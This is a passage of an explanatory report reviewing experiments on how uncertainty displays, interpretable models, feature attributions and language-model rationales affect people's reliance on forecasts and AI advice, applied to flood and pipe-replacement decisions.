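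Experiments have since compared the cone with other displays. Ruginski and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, showed each person one of five displays and asked how much damage a storm would do at a marked place. Three were versions of the cone, one had only the central line, and one showed many possible tracks as separate lines. People who saw a cone predicted more damage at places the storm would reach later. They were also more likely to think the display showed the storm growing. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, and it doesn't show the storm's size.

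People who saw the separate tracks predicted less damage at places later in the forecast. This judgment is easier to defend, because the tracks spread out over time and the storm becomes less likely to hit any one place.

In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) told students to assume that the storm would reach an oil rig marked on the map, and asked how large or how strong it would then be. They analysed responses from 179 students in the first experiment, who saw either a cone or separate tracks. Again, people took the cone's width as a sign of the storm's size. But in later experiments, people who used separate tracks to judge a single point could give too much weight to an individual track.

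That weakness matters for infrastructure because a levee manager is usually responsible for a single point. If her chart shows 20 possible river levels as 20 lines, she might pay too much attention to the one that barely rises above the levee. Counting the levels above the levee would avoid this, and a dot chart makes them easy to count. The participants in Padilla and colleagues' study were students with no duty to protect anything, so a trained manager might do better.

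### Catching a bus with a dot chart

Dot charts did well in an experiment by Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, in which people decided when to catch a bus whose arrival time was uncertain. They could miss the bus by going to the stop too late or waste time waiting by going too early, and they earned more for better choices. Some saw only a predicted arrival time. Others saw the uncertainty as dots, an interval, a curve or a line of text giving the chance that the bus would come after a certain time.

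People using a chart of 50 dots earned on average 97% of what the best possible choices would have earned, 5 percentage points more than with the predicted time alone. Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the cumulative chance that the bus had arrived did nearly as well. Text did worse, by an amount that depended on which probability it quoted. A sentence with one probability is useful only if that probability suits the reader's decision, but a dot chart lets each reader count from her own cut-off. The levee manager counts dots above 52 feet, and the owner of a riverside pumping station might count those above 46.

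People who saw only a predicted time were already earning about 92% of the maximum, so they had little room to improve by more than the 5 points gained. They were making an everyday choice with modest stakes, and they could practise it. An official deciding whether to raise a levee may make that decision only once in her career. It's reasonable to expect a dot chart to help her more, because she has no experience to make up for a missing probability, but the bus experiment didn't test that.

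The researchers also calculated the best choices from the probabilities shown in the charts. In effect, they assumed that the forecasts were calibrated, which a city can't take for granted.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when a system's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

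The researchers called the advice calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, as it was on eight puzzles. On seven others it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and on the remaining five the confidence was medium. Everyone saw all three kinds of advice without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Calibrated advice | Miscalibrated advice |
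|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Share of cases with appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Index of accepting wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of rejecting correct advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Misleading labels increased both overreliance and underreliance. People were more likely to follow wrong answers labeled as high-confidence and to reject right answers labeled as low-confidence.

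Some of this difference follows from the design, since anyone who pays attention to the labels will do better on puzzles where they point the right way. The size of the effect is still informative, because misleading labels removed nearly all the benefit of the advice. Of the 15 answers marked high or low, the label was helpful for eight and harmful for seven, so participants would have lost little by ignoring the labels, but they evidently used them. They also rated confident advice as clearly more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while calibration made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

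Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same kind of advice, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the result. The study also calls single answers "calibrated", but a flood forecaster's probabilities, like those for the pipes in Syracuse, can be checked only against a group of outcomes.

Such a group is hard to assemble for rare floods. The even chance at East Grand Forks is based on six crests in 12 outlooks, which would be unsurprising if the true chance were anywhere from about 20% to 80%. In the levee example, 12 springs with the same forecast would produce about two crests above 52 feet if the standard error is 3 feet and about three if it is 5. Twelve years is too short a record to show which standard error is right, although the two can lead to opposite decisions about the levee.

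Combining forecasts from many places gives more data but can hide a local problem. In 1997 the Red River crested within one or two feet of the outlook at every forecast point except East Grand Forks. The outlooks would have looked good on average, but that average would have been no use to East Grand Forks, where the error was largest. Flint's model similarly had a good overall ranking but made predictions that were far too high in some neighbourhoods.

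### Machine-learning flood forecasts

The same problem arises with Google's flood forecasting system, which covers rivers around the world. *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is an LSTM like the network in Cincinnati. It learned from thousands of river gauges and predicts the flow in rivers that have none. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead had precision and recall similar to or better than those of a leading global system's same-day estimates.

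Authorities can see the forecasts for free on Flood Hub, Google's public map, which covered more than 80 countries when the paper appeared. Google also sends alerts to people's phones and has worked with national agencies, including India's Central Water Commission and the Bangladesh Water Development Board. An official in a country with few gauges may have no other way to get a forecast several days ahead.

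For each day, the model predicts a range of possible flows with a probability for each, which is more than a single line on a chart requires. To test the system, the researchers took the median of that range and averaged it over three trained versions of the model. The median is a sensible choice for scoring forecasts, but the 49-foot forecast for Grand Forks was also roughly a median, and an official who sees only a median can mistake it for a maximum.

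Flood Hub compares the forecast with thresholds for "warning", "danger" and "extreme danger". These labels describe how severe a flood would be, not how likely it is. Many of the thresholds are return periods, such as the five-year flood, which a river has a 20% chance of reaching in any given year. That 20% comes from the river's past and does not change with the forecast. If this week's forecast crosses the five-year threshold, the chance of such a flood this week may be 55% or 95%, and the label would be the same. Some of Google's maps do grade areas by how likely they are to be under water, which is closer to what a levee manager needs.

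She would still have to convert the forecast to a height at her levee. At Grand Forks that conversion went badly wrong even though the river had a long record of measurements. A river without a gauge has no such record from which to draw a rating curve. A probability for the flow therefore understates her uncertainty about the height, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Nearing and colleagues compared their forecasts with measured flows, but did not study how officials read or responded to them. A useful trial for a levee manager would replay past floods and compare the decisions officials make from a severity label with those they make from a dot chart of heights at the levee.

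## Apartment-price experiments on transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a simple model helps people use it, an assumption behind the case for inherently interpretable models. The researchers ran four experiments on New York apartment prices with 3,800 members of the public and registered their hypotheses in advance. They kept the predictions the same and changed only the display, as researchers must to find out whether a display helps people decide.

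### One model, four presentations

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online and paid $2.50 each. They saw apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side, each described by eight facts such as floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. A model suggested a price using either two of the facts or all eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. About 250 people saw each of the four versions of the model, and another 250 had no model.

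The visible two-input model was a sum that anyone could do on a calculator:

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\,b+1{,}000\,s-260{,}000$$

where *b* is the number of bathrooms, *s* is the floor area in square feet and the price is in dollars. The eight-input version kept these numbers and added weights for the other six facts. For ordinary apartments in the test, both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation could explain a difference in what people did.

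Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then judged 12 more without feedback. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

- how close people's guesses came to the model's prediction
- how closely their own estimates followed the model on ten ordinary apartments
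- how far they moved away from the model on two unusual apartments, where its price was much too high

One of the unusual apartments was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million for the invented apartment, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

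### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

People who could see the two-input model were much better at guessing its output than the other groups, with an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations implied by the published test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input version with its workings hidden.

On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but the model alone did better still, so people's adjustments to its predictions made the estimates worse on average. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with a model did worse than people without one. Participants therefore relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments and too much for the two-bathroom apartment, where its prediction was bad.

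Showing people how the model worked increased their overreliance on it. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings stayed about 0.2 standard deviations closer to its inflated price than people who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ in how far they moved from the model's price, but the estimates of those who could see its workings were further from the real sale price.

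The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were the same, except that the harm on the three-bathroom apartment was somewhat larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, behind even those who saw no weights. They also made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but it appeared in both experiments.

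People could predict a model better and still correct it less well because the two tasks require different things. Predicting the model requires applying its formula, while correcting it requires noticing that the formula doesn't suit this apartment. Someone who works out $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment and then sees the model give the same figure may take the match as confirmation, although she has only repeated the model's mistake. People with a hidden model tended to guess a lower figure because they wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout. Their low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that it pulled the estimate down. A person can therefore score well on a simulation test and still miss the model's worst errors.

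The visible formula did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the unusual apartments by looking at the weight of $350,000 per bathroom and working out where it would go wrong. But they were looking for faults, as Con Edison's engineers had been, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

### Testing the information-overload explanation

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a suggestion:

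$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the first estimate, *u*<sub>2</sub> the revised one and *m* the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Participants gave about the same weight to the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Attributing the hidden predictions to a "human expert" instead of a model also made no clear difference, although the contractor's project manager in Flint had said that people would not trust a computer model.

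This time, people with a visible model were no worse at correcting its errors. The researchers proposed that the numbers on the screen had overloaded people in the earlier experiments and made them overlook the strange layouts. People who made their own estimate first had looked at the layout before any weights appeared. But the low guesses on the screen could also have caused the earlier difference, so the researchers ran a fourth experiment to separate the two explanations.

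The experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. Participants did not have to guess the model's output, so no earlier guess appeared on the screen. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people with a visible model again stayed closer to the wrong prices, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, people moved further from the model's price, and the difference between visible and hidden models disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10), though a small one may have remained.

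The experiment shows that the low guesses can't be the whole explanation, and it supports the idea that people failed to notice the layout. It is weaker evidence that they missed it because of information overload. A warning about the layout would help people who had missed it for any reason, and two weights and a subtraction are not much information. If the amount of information were the problem, people should have been clearly worse at catching errors with the visible eight-input model than with the visible two-input one. The researchers had seen no strong effect of the number of inputs on error-catching, so they dropped the eight-input version from this experiment.

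Alternatively, a visible sum may make a price look justified. People who are told that "each bathroom adds $350,000" have a reason for the price and may stop looking for problems. The warning would counteract that too. An experiment could separate the explanations by hiding the model's weights and showing as many irrelevant figures as there are weights. If overload is the cause, those figures should do as much harm as the real weights.

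Whatever the cause, the experiments point to two remedies: having people make their own estimate first and warning them about unusual cases. The evidence for the first remedy comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. The second worked under ideal conditions, since the warning appeared only where the model was badly wrong. A utility would need separate software to spot unusual pipes, and its engineers might learn to ignore the warnings if many were false.

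### Car prices and SHAP charts

The apartment experiments showed people a model's actual formula, but engineers are more likely to get a feature attribution. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of explanation on 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received advice from a machine-learning model, and 102 also saw a SHAP chart for each prediction. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time. The advice was then no better than a coin toss, and participants could benefit only by telling the good advice from the bad.

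Across 12 cars, participants on average gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 1.0 times and replaced a wrong answer with correct advice 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to giving up correct answers, both directly and through the other two ratings. The effects below are in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency:

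| Route | Effect on giving up correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct, with trust and responsibility held constant | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | +0.22 |
| Net effect | +0.17 |

The trust figure of 0.21 is the product of two links. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency went with a rise of 0.80 in trust, and each standard deviation of trust went with a rise of 0.27 in giving up correct answers. The responsibility figure is likewise the product of links of 0.66 and 0.33. Perceived transparency also had a net effect of +0.17 on accepting correct advice, though neither trust nor responsibility clearly accounted for it. People who found the AI transparent thus gave up correct answers more often and also accepted correct advice more often.

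Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations directly protect people from bad advice but indirectly make them more likely to follow it, and that the indirect effects are larger. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the table suggests. The researchers randomly assigned only the charts, which raised perceived transparency by 0.19. The rest of the analysis relates people's ratings to their own earlier behaviour, and someone who has just followed the AI several times may call it competent to justify doing so. The evidence for the protective effect is also weak (p = 0.045), and the effect appears only when trust and responsibility are held constant. Without those controls, perceived transparency correlates positively with giving up correct answers, at 0.14.

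Comparing the two groups directly is a better test of the charts. The published correlations imply that people who saw charts abandoned about 0.3 more correct answers in 12 than people who didn't, and accepted about 0.1 more pieces of correct advice. With 200 people, neither difference can be told apart from chance. The charts therefore had no measurable benefit and may have done slight harm.

### Explanations that are easy to check

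*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found a case where explanations did help. In five online studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some versions it also highlighted its route in red. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

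In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, improved accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right...") contained the same information but were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version.

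The researchers explain these results by costs and benefits. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or make the effort to check it. She tends to check when the likely benefit is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, but a simple version is that checking pays if

$$q\,d\,L>c$$

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice and *c* the cost of checking. In a large maze, solving the whole puzzle is a costly way to check, and a highlighted route makes checking much cheaper. In a small maze, checking is already cheap, so the route adds little.

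The fourth study varied the benefit of catching errors by paying people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. If advice is wrong one time in five, catching every error is worth an average of 0.2 cents a maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. In the fifth study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions. The difference was worth only about two cents, but it shows that they valued explanations that were easier to check.

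Under this account, the SHAP charts for used cars were unlikely to help. A chart might show that a car's mileage lowered its predicted price, but not whether the car was really worth less than $15,000. The third study has a related limitation, because the software can turn the route blue at a wall only if it has already detected the error, in which case it could reject the suggestion instead. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos notes that developers have few explanations that take much less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

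### Laborious decisions and unclear ones

Many decisions are hard because the evidence supports more than one answer, unlike a large maze, which takes a lot of work but has one right answer. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions by asking 200 people to identify a person's profession from a short biography, with suggestions from a model. About half of the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the most influential words. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI.

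Here explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, and the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder. Both this result and the maze result fit the idea that an explanation helps only if people can use it to check the answer, even though the two look like opposites. In a maze, people can check the route against the walls. If a biography could describe either a physician or a surgeon, highlighting the word "hospital" doesn't show which is correct. Zhang and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had made this argument about verification in general.

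The evidence for the benefit on easy decisions is modest. The researchers compared how far the wrong suggestions moved people from their unaided answers and found no clear difference between the groups with and without explanations at any level of difficulty.

Differences between people may matter too. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data on loan and hiring decisions. Feature attributions seemed to reduce overreliance among people who dislike effortful thinking and increase it among those who enjoy it, but this result comes from only 133 decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found no difference linked to this trait in the largest mazes.

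### What carries over to a city engineer

The engineer deciding which pipes to replace faces both kinds of difficulty. Checking the records behind a prediction is laborious, but it can often settle a question, such as whether a pipe's installation date is a guess or whether a contractor caused its last two breaks. Whether the pipe will break next year remains uncertain however much work she does. The maze results therefore support explanations that lead her quickly to a doubtful record much more than they support a chart showing that age contributed five percentage points.

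An engineer who knows pipes should be better than the online participants at noticing strange cases. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which feature attributions improved people's reliance on a model in a subject they knew well, but not in one they knew less about. However, people may not think of what they know when they look at a model's numbers. Most people know that a one-bedroom apartment seldom has three bathrooms, but many of the online participants still missed it.

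The stakes are also higher than 50 cents. Suppose that 30% of a city's excavations turn out to be unnecessary, each wasting $2,500, as in Flint. If checking the records takes $30 of staff time and reveals one in ten of the unnecessary excavations, each check saves $75 on average and is worth doing. Reading an attribution chart isn't worthwhile if it takes the same time but reveals only one in a hundred, because it then saves just $7.50. The example is invented, but it shows why higher stakes don't make every explanation worth reading. Time pressure also makes checking harder to justify. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool.

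The experiments are least informative about repeated use. Participants judged between about ten and 30 cases in one sitting, while an engineer may use the same model for years. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the two-input formula began to make estimates close to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction, apparently because they had learned the price per bathroom. An engineer who learns a readable model in this way may predict its output well, but her own estimate is then no longer an independent check.

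Accountability is the largest difference. The online participants didn't have to defend their answers, while an engineer may have to explain a burst main to her manager or the city council. Matschak and colleagues cite research showing that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision, which suggests that an engineer would defer less to the model. But an official who expects blame may also prefer whichever choice is easiest to defend. If the model is official policy, that could mean following it despite doubts, whereas in Flint it meant digging in every part of the city.

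Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgment before they see an explanation, and give a reason if they change it. Their experiment didn't test either step. A utility could test both by having some of its engineers follow them on old cases with known record errors, writing a sentence to explain each change. It could then compare how many errors these engineers catch with how many their colleagues catch when they see only the ranked list.

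## Written explanations from language models

Many people misread SHAP charts, including some who work with data for a living. A large language model can replace the chart with a paragraph. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes Explingo, a system that turns feature attributions into text. In the article's illustration, a complicated graph becomes a statement that a second floor "increases the predicted house price by $16,000". Users can adapt the style by giving the language model a few sample explanations. Alexandra Zytek, who led the work, told MIT that she eventually wants people to be able to have full conversations with a model about its predictions, to help them decide whether to rely on it.

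### From a chart to a paragraph

For the pipe under Mill Street, such a system could work in four steps:

1. The prediction model gives the pipe an 11% chance of breaking.
2. SHAP divides the nine points above the 2% average, giving five to age and four to material.
3. A program sends these figures to the language model, with instructions and some sample explanations.
4. The language model writes, "This pipe has an 11% chance of breaking, against an average of 2%. Its age adds five points and its material adds four."

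Even if the 11% is sound, errors can enter at step 2 or step 4. If SHAP's five points for age are unreliable, a paragraph that copies them correctly is unreliable too. Like the chart, such a paragraph also leaves out the interaction between age and material.

At step 4, the language model can misdescribe a good chart. It might write that "corrosion has weakened the old iron", as if someone had inspected the pipe, call 11% "high risk", or omit an input that lowered the prediction. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) gives the example of text reporting a "sharp decline" beside a chart with a rising line, and notes that software can flag such mismatches.

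That kind of check compares the text with the chart, so it can't show that the chart is wrong. Suppose the chart correctly describes the model for 80% of pipes, and the text correctly describes the chart 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are correct for only 76% of pipes, but a vendor who checks only the text against the chart can advertise 95%.

In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people had more confidence in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. These phrases are useful only if the model is wrong more often when it uses them, just as a numerical confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated.

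Explingo's text describes an existing attribution, so a reader can compare the two. In most of the experiments on written explanations, the language model gave the answer itself and then argued for it. There is no attribution to compare this argument with, and it may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

### Screening submissions at MIT

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied rationales of this kind in real decisions. MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs, runs annual competitions with up to $1 million in funding. The researchers had 228 people screen 48 submissions to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and decide which were good enough for the next round. The screeners' checklist had objective criteria, which they could settle by looking up facts, and subjective ones, which called for judgment.

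GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommended whether to pass or fail each submission and named the criteria for any failure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes all 228 people as experienced evaluators, but 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners. "Expert" meant someone connected with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, and a sponsor may know little about health care.

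People often followed the AI. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone about the 2026 version of the study, reports that people made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time without AI and about 75% of the time with either kind of advice. Lane and colleagues found that people with AI were also 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission.

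The researchers judged the decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,002 decisions. Its abstract reports that people screened better with either kind of advice than with no AI, and that rationales brought no further improvement. The 2026 version, which Wright quotes, instead reports that only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and that rationales substantially increased the number of good submissions that people rejected.

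The two versions therefore differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI, but both report that adding the rationale did not help. Neither the abstracts nor the press accounts give rates of accuracy or wrong rejection for each condition, so an agency can't use them to estimate how many good proposals it would wrongly reject because of a rationale.

Rationales did harm even though overall agreement with the AI was about 75% with or without them. To see how this can happen, suppose the AI recommends rejecting 50 proposals and passing 50. If people follow 75% of each kind of recommendation, agreement is 75% and they reject 50 proposals. If they follow 90% of the recommendations to reject and 60% of the recommendations to pass, agreement is still 75%, but they reject 65. A manager who monitors only how often staff agree with the software would not notice the 15 extra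 rejections.

### Why the rationales led to wrong rejections

When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no difference when the grounds were objective. This may be because screeners can look up whether a team has tested its product, for example, but have little to check a fluent argument against when the question is whether an idea is original enough.

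Rejection is also easier to justify. A submission passes only if nothing is seriously wrong with it, so one well-written criticism is enough to fail it and gives a screener who already has doubts a reason to act on them. According to Okoone, people also give bad news more weight than good, and a rejection commits nobody to spending money.

The conference abstract attributes people's agreement to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent across criteria. Consistency is poor evidence that the rationales are correct, because one model wrote them all and may have based them on a single misreading of the submission. A screener who sees three criticisms that fit together may still treat them as three separate findings.

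Screeners were also working quickly, and Lane and Boussioux link the results to the task's high mental load. Reading a rationale takes less effort than rereading a submission, so people who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit will often rely on the rationale without rechecking the submission. In a passage Wright quotes, the 2026 paper describes this as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

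Mouse-tracking data complicate this account. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. A rationale may help people who examine it, because it contains specific claims that they can find to be false. But people who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to reject it.

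*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people planning nurses' shifts with advice from an AI. Those given explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They did not accept significantly more of the AI's advice, and their confidence did not clearly change, though several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Checking the plan less makes a later mistake in it easier to miss, even when people don't accept more of the AI's advice.

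In the MIT experiment, a rejection was "wrong" if the four experts disagreed with it. Nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded, and experts can be wrong about unusual ideas. Infrastructure decisions can often be checked against firmer evidence, such as the condition of a pipe when a crew eventually digs it up.

Officials could also err in a different direction. In Flint, the equivalent of a wrong rejection would be leaving a lead pipe in the ground after reading a convincing paragraph about the house's age. But a paragraph about danger might prompt an official to inspect too much, since she may fear blame for a missed hazard more than for a wasted dig. The MIT experiment can't show which would happen.

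### Arguments for and against an answer

One way to keep a one-sided argument from persuading people too easily is to give them the other side as well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

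Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long intermediate text that the model generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw explanations supporting the answers, and the fifth saw explanations both for and against them. A different model wrote these explanations afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
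|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The paper's table only partly supports the abstract's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only arguments for and against helped them tell the difference. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against.

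The one-sided argument fits the abstract better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by less than four points for wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, yet they write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increase it.

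Showing people arguments for and against is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is thin. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, about seven percentage points less often than when they saw the answer alone. Each percentage in the table comes from roughly 100 judgments, and chance would often produce a seven-point difference between groups of that size. The main text reports no significance tests.

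Showing both sides could harm experts. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, against 61.5% for those who saw both sides. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, those who saw only the answer were right 46.7% of the time, against 56.7% for those who saw both sides. The first comparison probably rests on few judgments, because the researchers chose problems that were too hard for most participants. Still, an engineer who knows why a main broke might abandon a correct judgment if the software always supplies a fluent case against it.

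Ranking the explanations by how helpful people found them would have given the wrong order. In 83.0% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. They said the same of the actual reasoning traces in 56.5% of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct.

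*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

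Citing a source gives readers something to check outside the model's own text, which adding more argument doesn't. For Mill Street, the phrase "two breaks since 2020" could link to the repair crews' reports. But language models sometimes cite documents that don't exist or don't support the claim. Invented documents are less likely if software retrieves the link from the utility's records than if the language model writes it.

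### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of a written explanation depends on the task. The study used visual puzzles, in which people chose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, which required people to assess written arguments.

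In a preliminary study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

The main comparison involved 100 students for the visual puzzles and 80 for the logic questions, in groups of 20. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. "Errors corrected" is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one:

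| Task and support | Accuracy | AI's right answers followed | AI's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: written explanation | 53.5–60.5% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual: probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic: written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch claimed that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy on the visual puzzles than explanations did. The current paper withdraws that claim. Accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% with all four kinds of AI support, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in corrected errors is larger but also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

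The result for the logic questions is much firmer. People with written explanations clearly beat every other group, including one that read explanations by human experts. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

One possible reason for the contrast is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them line by line. If the explanation supports a wrong answer, she may notice a step that doesn't follow. To check a description of a visual puzzle, she must first picture the shapes it describes. The language model was also poor at counting shapes, and for some puzzles the researchers had to supply the counts before it wrote its explanation.

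The model often spread its probability over several answers on the visual puzzles, which was a useful sign of uncertainty, but on the logic questions it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Calibration might have made the probabilities more useful on the logic questions.

The two tasks also used different AI models, and on the visual puzzles the explanations and the probabilities came from different models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes. A fairer test would use one task and one model and vary only the quality of the probabilities or the form of the explanation.

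Predicting a pipe break is only loosely similar to either task. The model's explanation and the repair records are both in words, so an engineer can compare them as she would compare an argument with a logic question. But she can't deduce from the records that a pipe will break, so for that part of the decision she needs a calibrated probability. The explanation may quote that probability but can't make it more accurate.

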